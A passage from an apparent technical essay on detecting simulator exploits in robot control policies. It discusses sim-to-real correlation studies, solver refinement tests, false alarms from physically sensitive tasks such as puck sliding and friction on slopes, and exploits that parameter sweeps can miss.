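The curves for the wrist camera peaked sharply near its normal position. The best policy succeeded in 60% of episodes with the wrist camera moved and 85% with the external camera moved. Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark for policies with no additional training on simulation data, so a learned simulator exploit is not a plausible explanation. This is good evidence that ordinary brittleness can produce a narrow peak, although the parameter was visual, not physical.

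*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three simulators and on a real robot, using 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The tests varied the images, the layout, the wording of instructions and the objects. A new object may have a different weight and surface, but it also differs in shape and appearance, so the study did not isolate any physical parameter.

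The study tested whether the same changes hurt the policies most in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes to layout, language and images. One of the simulators, REALM, reproduced that order. The same comparison would be useful for physical parameters. If adding a kilogram hurts a policy on the real robot but not in simulation, the simulated profile is wrong, whether or not the policy uses an exploit.

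The researchers fine-tuned some of these policies on demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulators, so the policies are not a clean comparison group. Fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations per task made REALM's results match reality better, but with 20, the pattern of sensitivities matched less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers warn that too much adaptation can overfit a policy to artifacts of the simulator. Copying demonstrations is still less likely to produce an exploit than reinforcement learning, which can try many actions and keep whatever raises the score.

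A more direct experiment would run a solver refinement test on two policies for the same task, one trained on real data and one in the simulator. Suppose that at a smaller time step the real-data policy lost 3 percentage points and the simulator-trained policy lost 40. The smaller step could not have made the task much harder in general, so most of the simulator-trained policy's loss would need another explanation. None of these three studies included this experiment.

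### False alarms

Some real tasks are very sensitive to a physical parameter. Suppose a robot slides a puck at 1 meter per second toward a target. The puck travels v²/(2μg), or 17.0 centimeters at a friction coefficient of 0.30 and 15.4 centimeters at 0.33. If the target allows an error of 1 centimeter either way, a 10% change in friction makes a perfectly aimed shot miss. A person making the same shot would miss too. Most fine assembly is similarly sensitive to position, since a small offset can stop a peg from entering its hole.

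A parameter change can also make the task impossible. An object can rest on a 20-degree slope only if the coefficient of friction is at least tan 20°, or about 0.36. If a sweep lowers it to 0.3, every policy that has to stand still on the slope without holding on to something will fail. The humanoid's failure with stiff joint springs may have been partly of this kind.

Solver tests can also raise false alarms. A policy may have adjusted its timing to the slightly soft or delayed contacts of a coarse simulation, even though a real robot could perform its motion. This policy would fail when the simulation is refined, but retraining it at the finer setting should restore the return with a similar motion and no unexplained energy.

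### Misses

A sweep will miss an exploit that works at every value tested. The exploit in Feldt's braking software, for example, may have worked across aircraft masses. A policy trained on a wide range of parameters is especially hard to judge with a sweep, because training rewards exploits that work across that range.

A perturbation test can also miss an exploit when the simulator links one parameter to another. A simple contact vibrates at a frequency of √(k/m), where k is its stiffness and m is the mass resting on it. Many integration errors depend on this frequency multiplied by the time step. Doubling a box's mass in MuJoCo also doubles k, so the frequency doesn't change. A mass sweep could therefore leave a vibration exploit intact, even though a real box with twice the mass on the same surface would vibrate about 29% more slowly. Changing the contact time constant or the time step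 would be a better test.

Some exploits may depend on two parameters together. For example, the solver may become unstable only when a light foot is combined with stiff contacts. A policy trained near that combination could find the instability by accident. Two-parameter grids are therefore most useful for parameters that appear in the same part of the calculation, such as contact stiffness and foot mass.

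The hardest exploits to find depend on something nobody varied. PhysX's triangle threshold was a constant in the source code, so it would not appear on a list of simulator settings. A test of object size might have helped reveal it. The threshold applies to the square of an area, which grows with the fourth power of length, so making the right triangle described earlier 4% larger would have moved it across the limit. But few testers who know the real basket's size would think to vary it by 4% in simulation.
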